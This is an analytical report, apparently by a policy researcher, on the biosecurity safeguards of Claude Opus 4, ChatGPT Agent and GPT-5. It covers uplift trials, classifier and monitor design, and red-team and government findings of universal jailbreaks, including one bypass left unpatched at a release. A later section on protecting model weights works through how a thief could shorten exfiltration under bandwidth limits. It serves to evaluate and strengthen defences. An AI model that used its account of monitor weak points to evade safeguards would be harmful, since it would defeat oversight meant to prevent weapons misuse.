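But the trial differed from the situation described in the thresholds. Some differences could make it underestimate the danger. Participants had 156 hours, while Anthropic's threshold allows up to a year. They were paid volunteers rather than people determined to do harm, and they used ordinary chat products without specialised biology tools. Other differences could make it overestimate the danger. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one project. Active Site notes that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler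 to build than influenza. A real attempt would therefore meet obstacles that the trial removed, and it is unclear how much a model would help with those.

The trial found no clear uplift on its main measure, which neither confirms nor refutes the declarations. Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they could not exclude serious uplift, and a moderate effect remains quite possible. But the trial does weaken any direct inference from test scores to danger, because the best estimate of the gain in the laboratory was 1.4-fold, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on written questions with many of the same models.

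The result surprised both experts and forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, some of them experts in virology or biosecurity and others forecasters with a strong record. The median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most left their estimate unchanged or lowered it, which is about right for one underpowered trial.

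Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a METR post by one of the people who ran it. He suggests running a trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean. This one cost $1.9 million, less than he estimates LAB-Bench cost, and he considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. He accepts the delay between trials only for models whose safeguards a developer can still tighten after release, which excludes open-weight models.

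How far the 2025 result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. Better models can't do much for novices who lack manual skill, but they can help those who failed because of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. Assembling DNA was one of the tasks that stopped most participants, so better advice on it could make a noticeable difference. The forecasters still expected slow change. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

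## How the safeguards on model outputs work

The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. An ordinary user of Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent has to get past several layers of output safeguards, so the danger depends on both what the model can do and how well those safeguards work.

### The assumption behind both designs

Anthropic and OpenAI built their safeguards around similar assumptions about attackers. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI reached nearly the same view after working with biosecurity experts to map the stages of a weapons project and identify the steps where failure would stop or badly delay an attacker. On this view, blocking a long chain of assistance matters more than blocking any single fact.

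Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed Anthropic's classifiers, argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model gives a novice serious help only if its answers are reliable, detailed and available for nearly every question. A universal jailbreak would provide all of this, which is why both companies concentrate on preventing one. To show how much partial protection might achieve, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project needed detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call their probability model illustrative. Its weakest assumption is independence, because a trick that works at one step may well work at the next. An attacker can also retry or look elsewhere for a missing answer.

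Anthropic also admits that a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, though it thinks the safeguards reduce this risk too. Its own planning trial gives some reason for concern, because two days of using Opus 4 without safeguards improved people's plans considerably. However, fixing the remaining errors would probably have taken more help.

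### A dangerous request to Claude Opus 4

Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 4 for detailed help with one stage of making a biological weapon. A classifier, which is a separate language model, reads the request and can block it. If the request gets through, Opus 4's refusal training should make it decline. If Opus 4 starts to answer, classifiers also check the answer as it is written and can stop it.

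Anthropic calls these Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not do. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into those it prohibits, those relevant to weapons but possibly legitimate, and those that are clearly harmless. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category. In the research version, Sharma and colleagues also translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreak techniques, so the classifiers would recognise the same request in many forms. The harmless examples teach the classifiers what to let through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

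After each token (a word or part of a word), the research version's output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set limit, the answer stops. In training, Sharma and colleagues grade the classifier on (1 − ω)*s* + ω*m*, where *s* is the score at the current token and *m* is the highest score so far, and raise ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of the process. Training therefore starts by grading each token's score separately, which keeps early learning stable, and shifts to grading the highest score, which matches real use, where one high score ends the answer permanently.

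Anthropic also tries to find and fix jailbreaks that get past these defences. Slower and more powerful classifiers search stored conversations for harmful exchanges, within privacy limits, but can't stop an answer in progress. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

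When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations on it and train a new classifier to block them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training a classifier on variations of the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new classifier could take days. Anthropic expects some attacks to need entirely new defences, which could take months.

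Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checks who they are, how secure their systems are and whether they have followed its rules. It continues to monitor the organisations it exempts and can switch the classifiers back on.

Anthropic deliberately excludes single, commonly available facts, jailbreaks that are not universal, and dangers unrelated to CBRN weapons from the scope of the safeguards. The first classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, so the model was trained to refuse requests about chemical weapons, but no specialised classifier screened for them. Anthropic believed biological weapons accounted for "the vast majority of the risk", according to a footnote quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a third-party site.

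### The same request to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI also began with a written classification. The first category is weapons help that has almost no legitimate use. The second is "high risk dual use" biology, meaning practical help that could serve vaccine research or a weapon. The third is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse everything in the first category and to give no detailed, actionable help in the second.

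If the Agent produces a dangerous answer, the answer must still pass a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides where the answer falls in the classification and whether the user may see it. This saves money because the slower model reads only content about biology. The monitor covers all of the Agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

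OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find users trying to make a weapon and ban their accounts. It tries to catch those who return under another name and may report extreme cases to the police. To test this process, OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through it. Every active red-teamer was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The test was easy because the red-teamers had no reason to hide their attacks.

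A remediation team fixes jailbreaks that OpenAI finds in its traffic, on social media or through a bug bounty. In the bounty, selected researchers try to get a model to answer a series of questions using a single jailbreak strategy, which directly tests for a universal jailbreak.

At launch, OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. These customers would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the system would still block help with weapons. Anthropic's exemptions likewise switch off only some of the classifiers' actions.

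OpenAI's system covers the danger of helping experts make or modify known biological threats, which Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 does not focus on. But the two-tier monitor described in the system card covers only biology, although OpenAI treated the Agent as High in both biology and chemistry. OpenAI concedes that users might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the Agent's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer, but it thinks this material is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

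### What the developers measured

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the classifiers. The first, a prototype, put robustness ahead of everything else. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for bounties of up to $15,000. None of the attacks they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype showed that strong protection was possible, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any commercial product.

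The second version used smaller classifiers and a list that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds not seen in training, the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5%. The share of Claude.ai conversations refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The narrow topic probably helped, because the same method with the prototype's list for CBRN weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. No human attackers targeted this version, so the 5% does not show how well it would resist someone who learns from each failure.

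Anthropic used neither version on Opus 4. Before the launch, it tested release candidates of its classifiers on 10,000 prompts that used known jailbreak methods to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, and they blocked 99.7%. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an outside bug bounty on an early version of the classifiers, compared with 93.1% for Anthropic's previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Each attack in the set had obtained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These results are encouraging, but they too come from fixed sets of prompts.

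OpenAI's figure for o3 has the same limitation. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours on the model and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI later simulated running its biological monitor on these conversations, and the monitor missed four, a blocking rate of 98.7%. Given sampling error alone, the true miss rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%. More importantly, the simulation didn't account for people trying something else after being blocked. OpenAI acknowledged this in o3's system card and relied on human monitoring to address it.

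For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI published a separate result for each layer:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Refusal training | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Topic classifier | Sample representing ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of what it flagged was biology |
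| Reasoning monitor | Borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous |

The reasoning monitor's 83.8% is well below the 98.7% for o3, but OpenAI chose harder material for the later test, so the figures don't show a decline.

The layers' combined effect can be estimated roughly from their separate results. On the hardest prompts, 12.1% of the Agent's responses were unsafe. If the monitor's two tiers catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of these, then 2.4% of such requests, about one in 42, get a dangerous answer. The real figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past one layer may also get past the next, or lower, because the reasoning monitor's test was unusually hard. Someone who can keep trying therefore has a fair chance of eventually getting one dangerous answer. This is why it matters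 that account bans limit the number of attempts, and why both companies worry more about a method that works every time.

### What legitimate biologists lose

A low overall refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group of users. If one conversation in 200 is about advanced biology and a classifier wrongly blocks a fifth of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but biologists find the model unreliable for their work.

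Anthropic's own tests suggest that its classifiers could wrongly block legitimate virologists. Its release candidates blocked 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. A question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer. Anthropic reports this as evidence of good coverage, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so many of these blocks would be wrongful refusals for a virologist with no bad intentions.

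Retraining safeguards to stop jailbreaks can also make them block more harmless questions. In Anthropic's retraining experiment, the share of wrongly blocked questions in a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought it could reverse this by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

OpenAI also set its system to catch as much dangerous content as possible and acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses. In testing, about 35% of what its reasoning monitor flagged was not dangerous by the experts' labels, and red-teamers reported 25 cases in which the Agent was needlessly cautious about safe biology. OpenAI's rule against detailed help with high-risk dual-use biology also applies to people developing vaccines and treatments.

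Exemptions and trusted access are meant to solve this problem, but they suit established institutions best. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with. A student, a small start-up or a laboratory new to the company may find it harder to qualify.

### Why the developers considered the layers sufficient

Anthropic's policy required protection that was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, the company interprets this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledges that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every route or stop every attempt, but considers that out of proportion to the benefit.

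Anthropic considered universal jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search the most important way around the safeguards. Such jailbreaks existed for most AI models at the time. Anthropic expected one that worked well against Opus 4 to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It argued that these jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that few people would look for them because the classifiers block so little, and that it would notice and fix them quickly.

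Anthropic's evidence that its classifiers were hard to beat came mainly from a public challenge that used older classifiers for chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic warned that the deployed classifiers might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to refuse less.

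Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks often make the model less useful. It asked 24 novices to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned that other jailbreaks might weaken the model's abilities less.

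The estimate of one day in five to ten would still give an attacker 9 to 18 days of access over a three-month project. Someone who could save up questions for those days might lose little, although a person whose experiment has just failed would often have to wait for advice. The estimate also depends on how often new jailbreaks appear. If each takes five days to fix, new ones can appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days for the estimate to hold. Anthropic had evidence that it could retrain quickly but, at launch, no record of how often people would break the deployed system.

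Anthropic considered six other routes unlikely. An attacker might find a jailbreak alone, buy one, misuse an exemption, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that someone else had released, or piece together dangerous knowledge from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to block attempts of this last kind, but that describes its intent rather than a test result.

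OpenAI's case has the same structure. The company acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch, but judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because finding one would be hard, users who tried might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to find and fix any that became public. It cited its novice quizzes to show that users could not extract dangerous knowledge bit by bit, but one-hour quizzes provide little evidence about someone who spends weeks collecting small pieces.

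Both arguments show that the safeguards make misuse harder, especially for a novice who relies on jailbreaks found online. They provide less evidence that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, because bug bounties and forum monitoring work only if someone reports or shares the jailbreak.

### Later classifiers

Anthropic has since replaced much of the original design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately, because each could look harmless alone. Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. The first version cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced.

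To reduce computation, Anthropic adopted two stages, as OpenAI had done. The first stage in its final system is a probe, a very simple classifier that reuses the main model's calculations and so adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a harmful exchange. In principle, this lets ordinary biology through without a second check, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

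The table compares the systems. A serious break here means a jailbreak that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious breaks found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
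| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to verify. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because there were few breaks. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in the new system's favour about one time in seven. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between tests. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the rate for the system they were replacing was already only 0.073%.

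Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Paid participants had also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe. But experts from outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

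## How outside testers and reviewers judged the output safeguards

Government institutes, specialist organisations and paid volunteers tested the output safeguards by trying to break them, while policy analysts and journalists assessed what the developers had published. The testers could see the safeguards fail, but they depended on the developers for access, and the developers published most of the testers' results. The analysts and journalists were more independent but had much less evidence.

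Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the deepest access. SecureBio's published work on these models covered their capabilities and the likely routes to harm, but not the strength of the safeguards.

### What testers found in ChatGPT Agent

Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to get as much dangerous help from it as they could. They made 179 submissions, considering 110 unsafe and sending in the other 69 for review. Only 16 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI reports that before the launch it either fixed the cause of each one or decided that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures could be anywhere from 0 to 16.

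At least 94 (110 − 16) of the submissions that the experts thought unsafe therefore fell below OpenAI's limits. OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree with its policy about what is dangerous, especially in dual-use research, but says the policy is more likely to block harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. FAR.AI warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the Agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. But it concluded that the Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

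AISI, which had access to OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' chains of thought that an ordinary attacker would not see, got further. It started with o3 and an earlier set of protections, and over four rounds of attack and repair it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. When it published the system card, it still planned to give AISI the updated system for more testing, so readers at launch had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

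The difference between AISI's and FAR.AI's findings suggests that a short test with ordinary access can miss serious weaknesses. It doesn't show how long an attacker without AISI's inside information would have needed to find them.

CAISI also had early access, but OpenAI published no separate result for CAISI's tests of the biological safeguards. CAISI's best-known finding was about computer security. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That speed is encouraging, though a conventional software flaw may be easier to fix than a jailbreak.

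### What testers found in GPT-5

OpenAI protected gpt-5-thinking with the same monitoring models it used for ChatGPT Agent. Gpt-5-thinking was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface developers use to build their own products. An attacker could therefore pose as a developer or one of a developer's customers.

OpenAI published more about the effort behind these tests than it had for the Agent:

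| Testers | Effort | Result | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology doctorates, using the API | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of which gave practically useful information | The monitor would have blocked all three |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Several partial vulnerabilities; one possible way past the monitoring, with much worse answers | Some fixes under way, more to follow after release |
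| Participants on Gray Swan, a platform for attacking AI models | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports (0.98%) | In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked 58; the other two were grading errors |
| AISI | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model alone; one that got past every layer | "Being patched" at release |

The doctoral-level testers reported a possible jailbreak about every eight hours, but a practically useful one only about every 127 hours. Most attacks that extracted forbidden content would therefore have been little help to someone building a weapon. In a separate side-by-side comparison, red-teamers found a modest improvement, judging gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67%.

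Even if none of the 60 sampled Gray Swan reports would have got past the monitor, as many as about 5% of all 277 reports, or about a dozen, could have done so, assuming the sample was representative. Getting past it would have been slow, however, because the system blocked people trying to jailbreak it about once every four messages.

AISI's complete bypass is the most serious result because OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished the fix. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. But it had switched off account bans for AISI's testing, so AISI's success does not show whether a ban would have come in time. OpenAI's own test of its bans was easy, and a real attacker might spread the work over several accounts. Until the patch was ready, protection against this jailbreak depended on account bans, one of the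 least tested parts of the system.

OpenAI also did not make clear which other vulnerabilities remained. It wrote that it had outlined FAR.AI's unaddressed findings in the section on remaining risks, but that section covers only broad problems, such as disagreements about policy and misuse through the API.

In its September account, OpenAI says that its team and AISI's met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5, and that AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement and its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger, and by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI does not say whether it had closed the complete bypass from August.

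The September account also refers to more than 5,000 hours of testing the biological safeguards. But in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives that figure as the total for all its red-teaming, including other subjects such as violent attacks. The card lists only about 460 hours specifically for biology (380 + 80), although several biological campaigns have no published hours. If both documents refer to the same testing, the September figure overstates how much of it concerned biology.

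### What testers found in Claude Opus 4

Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming found several ways to get information about biological weapons past the model's classifiers. Anthropic describes most of the extracted answers as much worse than those of an unprotected model, but says this varied. It had identified effective fixes for all the weaknesses. Anthropic does not report how many jailbreaks these tests found or how many hours they took, so the results are harder to assess than those of the GPT-5 campaigns.

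The detailed figures come from the earlier public challenge, which used older classifiers for chemical weapons. Each of the four people who answered all eight questions needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Going from seven answers to eight took at least three hours. Even a "universal" jailbreak, one that worked across the whole set, needed adjusting for each question.

Anthropic also used this challenge as evidence that jailbreaks make a model less helpful. Across the eight questions, successful answers averaged about 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for an unprotected model. But participants only had to reach a passing score, and Anthropic acknowledges that many probably stopped there. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected ones, at 4.8 against 4.4. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much detail a person could get by continuing.

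CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers, on models including Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection, details of the safeguards' design and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic's descriptions imply at least four universal jailbreaks, but the company does not give a total or say which ones worked on the released version.

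One of these jailbreaks exposed a weakness too general for a single patch, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards. Another was recent, and Anthropic was still using it to improve the system in September. In May, the company had said that effective fixes were available for the weaknesses then known. The government testers found more weaknesses, at least one of which required more than a single patch.

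### What government testers have reported since

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. At least for expert attackers, this weakens Anthropic's argument that an attacker who gets past the classifiers will probably receive degraded help.

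The institute also found clear progress when it compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, handled requests for biological misuse. Bypassing the first system's safeguards took 10 minutes with a public jailbreak, while the second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. It did not name the systems, so the seven-hour figure cannot be attributed to Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

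The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a broad claim to base on one attack on each of two systems. AISI's own report emphasises that progress was uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain dangerous requests without any jailbreak.

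In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, AISI's Xander Davies attributes the gains in safeguards mainly to targeted investment. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, though he calls hours of work a rough measure. AISI also found that a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so greater capability alone doesn't make models safe from jailbreaks. Davies says "we're a long way from cracking it" and expects attackers to keep improving too.

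Automation may already be making those hours less meaningful. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Once someone has built such a method, each new jailbreak may take much less human work. The announcement does not show that an ordinary attacker could build one, but the method weakens any defence that relies on jailbreaks requiring a lot of expert work.

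### What reviewers made of the published record

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave OpenAI the most favourable verdict. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praises the company for acting without definitive evidence of danger, publishing a detailed system card, inviting outside red-teamers and planning continuous monitoring. She recommends these practices to other developers.

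Teran mainly praises OpenAI's process and design. She writes that "the real test" will be how the protections perform in practice, and asks how well they resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers for trusted access and how quickly it can stop a malicious user. The outside tests provide some evidence about resistance to jailbreaks, but little about trusted access, which OpenAI was still building, or about how quickly OpenAI would notice an attacker who was trying to stay hidden.

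The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a change in the developers' argument. When OpenAI released o3, it argued that the model was below High, so even someone who beat the safeguards would not get the level of help its policy was meant to prevent. It could not make that argument for ChatGPT Agent, so it had to show that the safeguards would hold even if the model was dangerous, and every universal jailbreak became evidence against its case for release.

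OpenAI does not dispute this, and its case for release, like Anthropic's for Opus 4, depends on the safeguards. This makes the outside tests more important, but if testers break a system and the developer then repairs it, the published results describe the old version. Outsiders can't tell how hard the repaired version is to break until someone tests it again.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the view of Transformer, a publication about AI, that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to avoid a serious biological risk. This criticism concerns the lack of outside control, so it would stand even if the safeguards worked perfectly. OpenAI's closest answer is that outside testing builds accountability and trust. But OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their work with the government institutes as voluntary. Such testing can expose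 a weakness but doesn't let the tester delay a release. A developer can also publish nothing at launch, as xAI did with Grok 4.

The Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven companies had run a human uplift trial. Without a good estimate of how much an unprotected model would help a novice, nobody can say precisely how much protection is enough.

### Three standards for adequate safeguards

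Whether the safeguards were adequate also depends on the standard used. The strictest standard is that no universal jailbreak exists. Every system that AISI tested failed it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to meet it. Testing could never prove that a system met this standard, because testers might have missed a jailbreak.

A more practical standard is that nobody can find a universal jailbreak without a lot of effort. Anthropic's policy comes close to this by requiring red-teaming to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The older chemical classifiers did fairly well by this standard, since the four successful people took about 50 hours each on average. GPT-5 also did fairly well against FAR.AI, which found no complete jailbreak with high-quality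 answers in 80 hours.

Fifty hours is a serious obstacle for someone who is merely curious, but not for a group prepared to work for months on a weapon. The skill required is probably the bigger obstacle. However, the thresholds define novices as people with little experience of biology, and such people could still be good at attacking AI systems or know someone who is. The results therefore support the claim that the safeguards stop most people, but not the claim that they stop every novice the thresholds cover.

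The third standard allows jailbreaks as long as the developer fixes them before anyone uses them to cause harm. Anthropic's policy also includes this requirement, and OpenAI relies on it in its argument for release. ChatGPT Agent has the best record on this standard, because OpenAI reports patching all seven of AISI's universal jailbreaks. GPT-5 does worse, because OpenAI released it with one complete bypass unfixed. Anthropic fixed many of the weaknesses the government testers found, but was still working on one in September.

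Everyone who found these jailbreaks reported them. The results show that the companies respond when a cooperative tester finds a weakness, but not how soon they would discover one that an attacker kept secret. The results also do not contradict Anthropic's estimate of how often a universal jailbreak would be available, because that estimate covered only jailbreaks anyone could find online, and the government testers reported theirs privately.

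A count of jailbreaks also gives a jailbreak that produces vague answers the same weight as one that produces complete answers. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, alongside details of its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5. If developers and testers adopted a shared scale for biology, outsiders could at least compare the seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent with the one that remained open in GPT-5.

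## Protecting the model weights from theft

A jailbreak gets answers out of a model that still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can find and fix the weakness. Someone who steals the weights can run a private copy without the output safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Anthropic describes the result as "persistent and unfettered access", which would allow the long series of exchanges it expects a novice to need.

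Few novices could steal a frontier model themselves, or run one if they did. Harm could more plausibly come from a skilled group stealing the weights for money or commercial advantage, and the copy later spreading. If the stolen weights reached the internet, they would be as hard to control as weights the developer had published.

Which version the thief takes also matters, because a helpful-only version has no refusal training to undo. OpenAI mentions additional security controls against theft of the helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent but does not describe them.

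### Which attackers the ASL-3 standard covers

Under ASL-2, Anthropic needs security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The Anthropic policy in force when Claude Opus 4 launched divides the attackers as follows:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks from software flaws nobody has yet reported |
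| States | Broad attacks that do not single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it; anyone a state has compromised |

Anthropic's security target does not cover the strongest outside attackers because Anthropic expects the model to add little to the harm they could already do. This reasoning suits a threshold about novices, since a state that can break into Anthropic can presumably also hire biologists, but it is weaker if the attacker then leaks the model or loses it to someone else.

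### How the controls would slow a thief

Anthropic considered six ways an attacker might try to steal the weights, including infected laptops, tampered software and break-ins at its offices. It introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and described four of them in some detail.

If a criminal group tricks an Anthropic employee into opening an infected file, the malicious program should fail to start, because Anthropic's laptops use an allowlist, which lets only approved programs run. Anthropic claims only that the allowlist and the company's detection software block "less sophisticated malware", so a more skilled attacker might get through.

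An attacker who takes over an Anthropic employee's account still needs permission to access the weights. Anyone who requests it must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. One stolen account should therefore not be enough, although the attacker might wait for the employee to make a genuine request and misuse the session once a colleague has approved it.

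The group might instead try to change the software that handles the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to this code, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a designated team for each critical part. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files.

Finally, Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth control. The weights are a large file, so the limit is meant to make copying them out take a long time. Anthropic considers this control more unusual and experimental than the others, and did not include it in its October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 measures.

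A simple illustration shows how much difference the limit can make. Assume a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, which makes a file of two terabytes. The copying time is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate:

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
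| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |

These figures are invented, since Anthropic gives neither the size of Opus 4 nor its actual limits. The limit gives the security team more time to notice unusual traffic and block it, but doesn't stop the theft by itself. A thief could reduce the 23 days to about six by compressing the file to half a byte per parameter, though the model would lose some quality. Anthropic also can't set the limit below the traffic it needs to serve its customers.

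When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker already deep inside its systems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

### What Anthropic reported about its own compliance

Under the standard, roughly 5–10% of employees should work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. The company also holds several general security certifications, some of which required outside audits.

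There is less evidence about the new controls themselves. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested what Anthropic calls important improvements, but the company does not name the auditors or publish their findings. A design review can't show whether staff follow the plan every day, so the standard also calls for checks on a sample of controls in operation. It requires Anthropic to plan these audits but not to complete them before a release.

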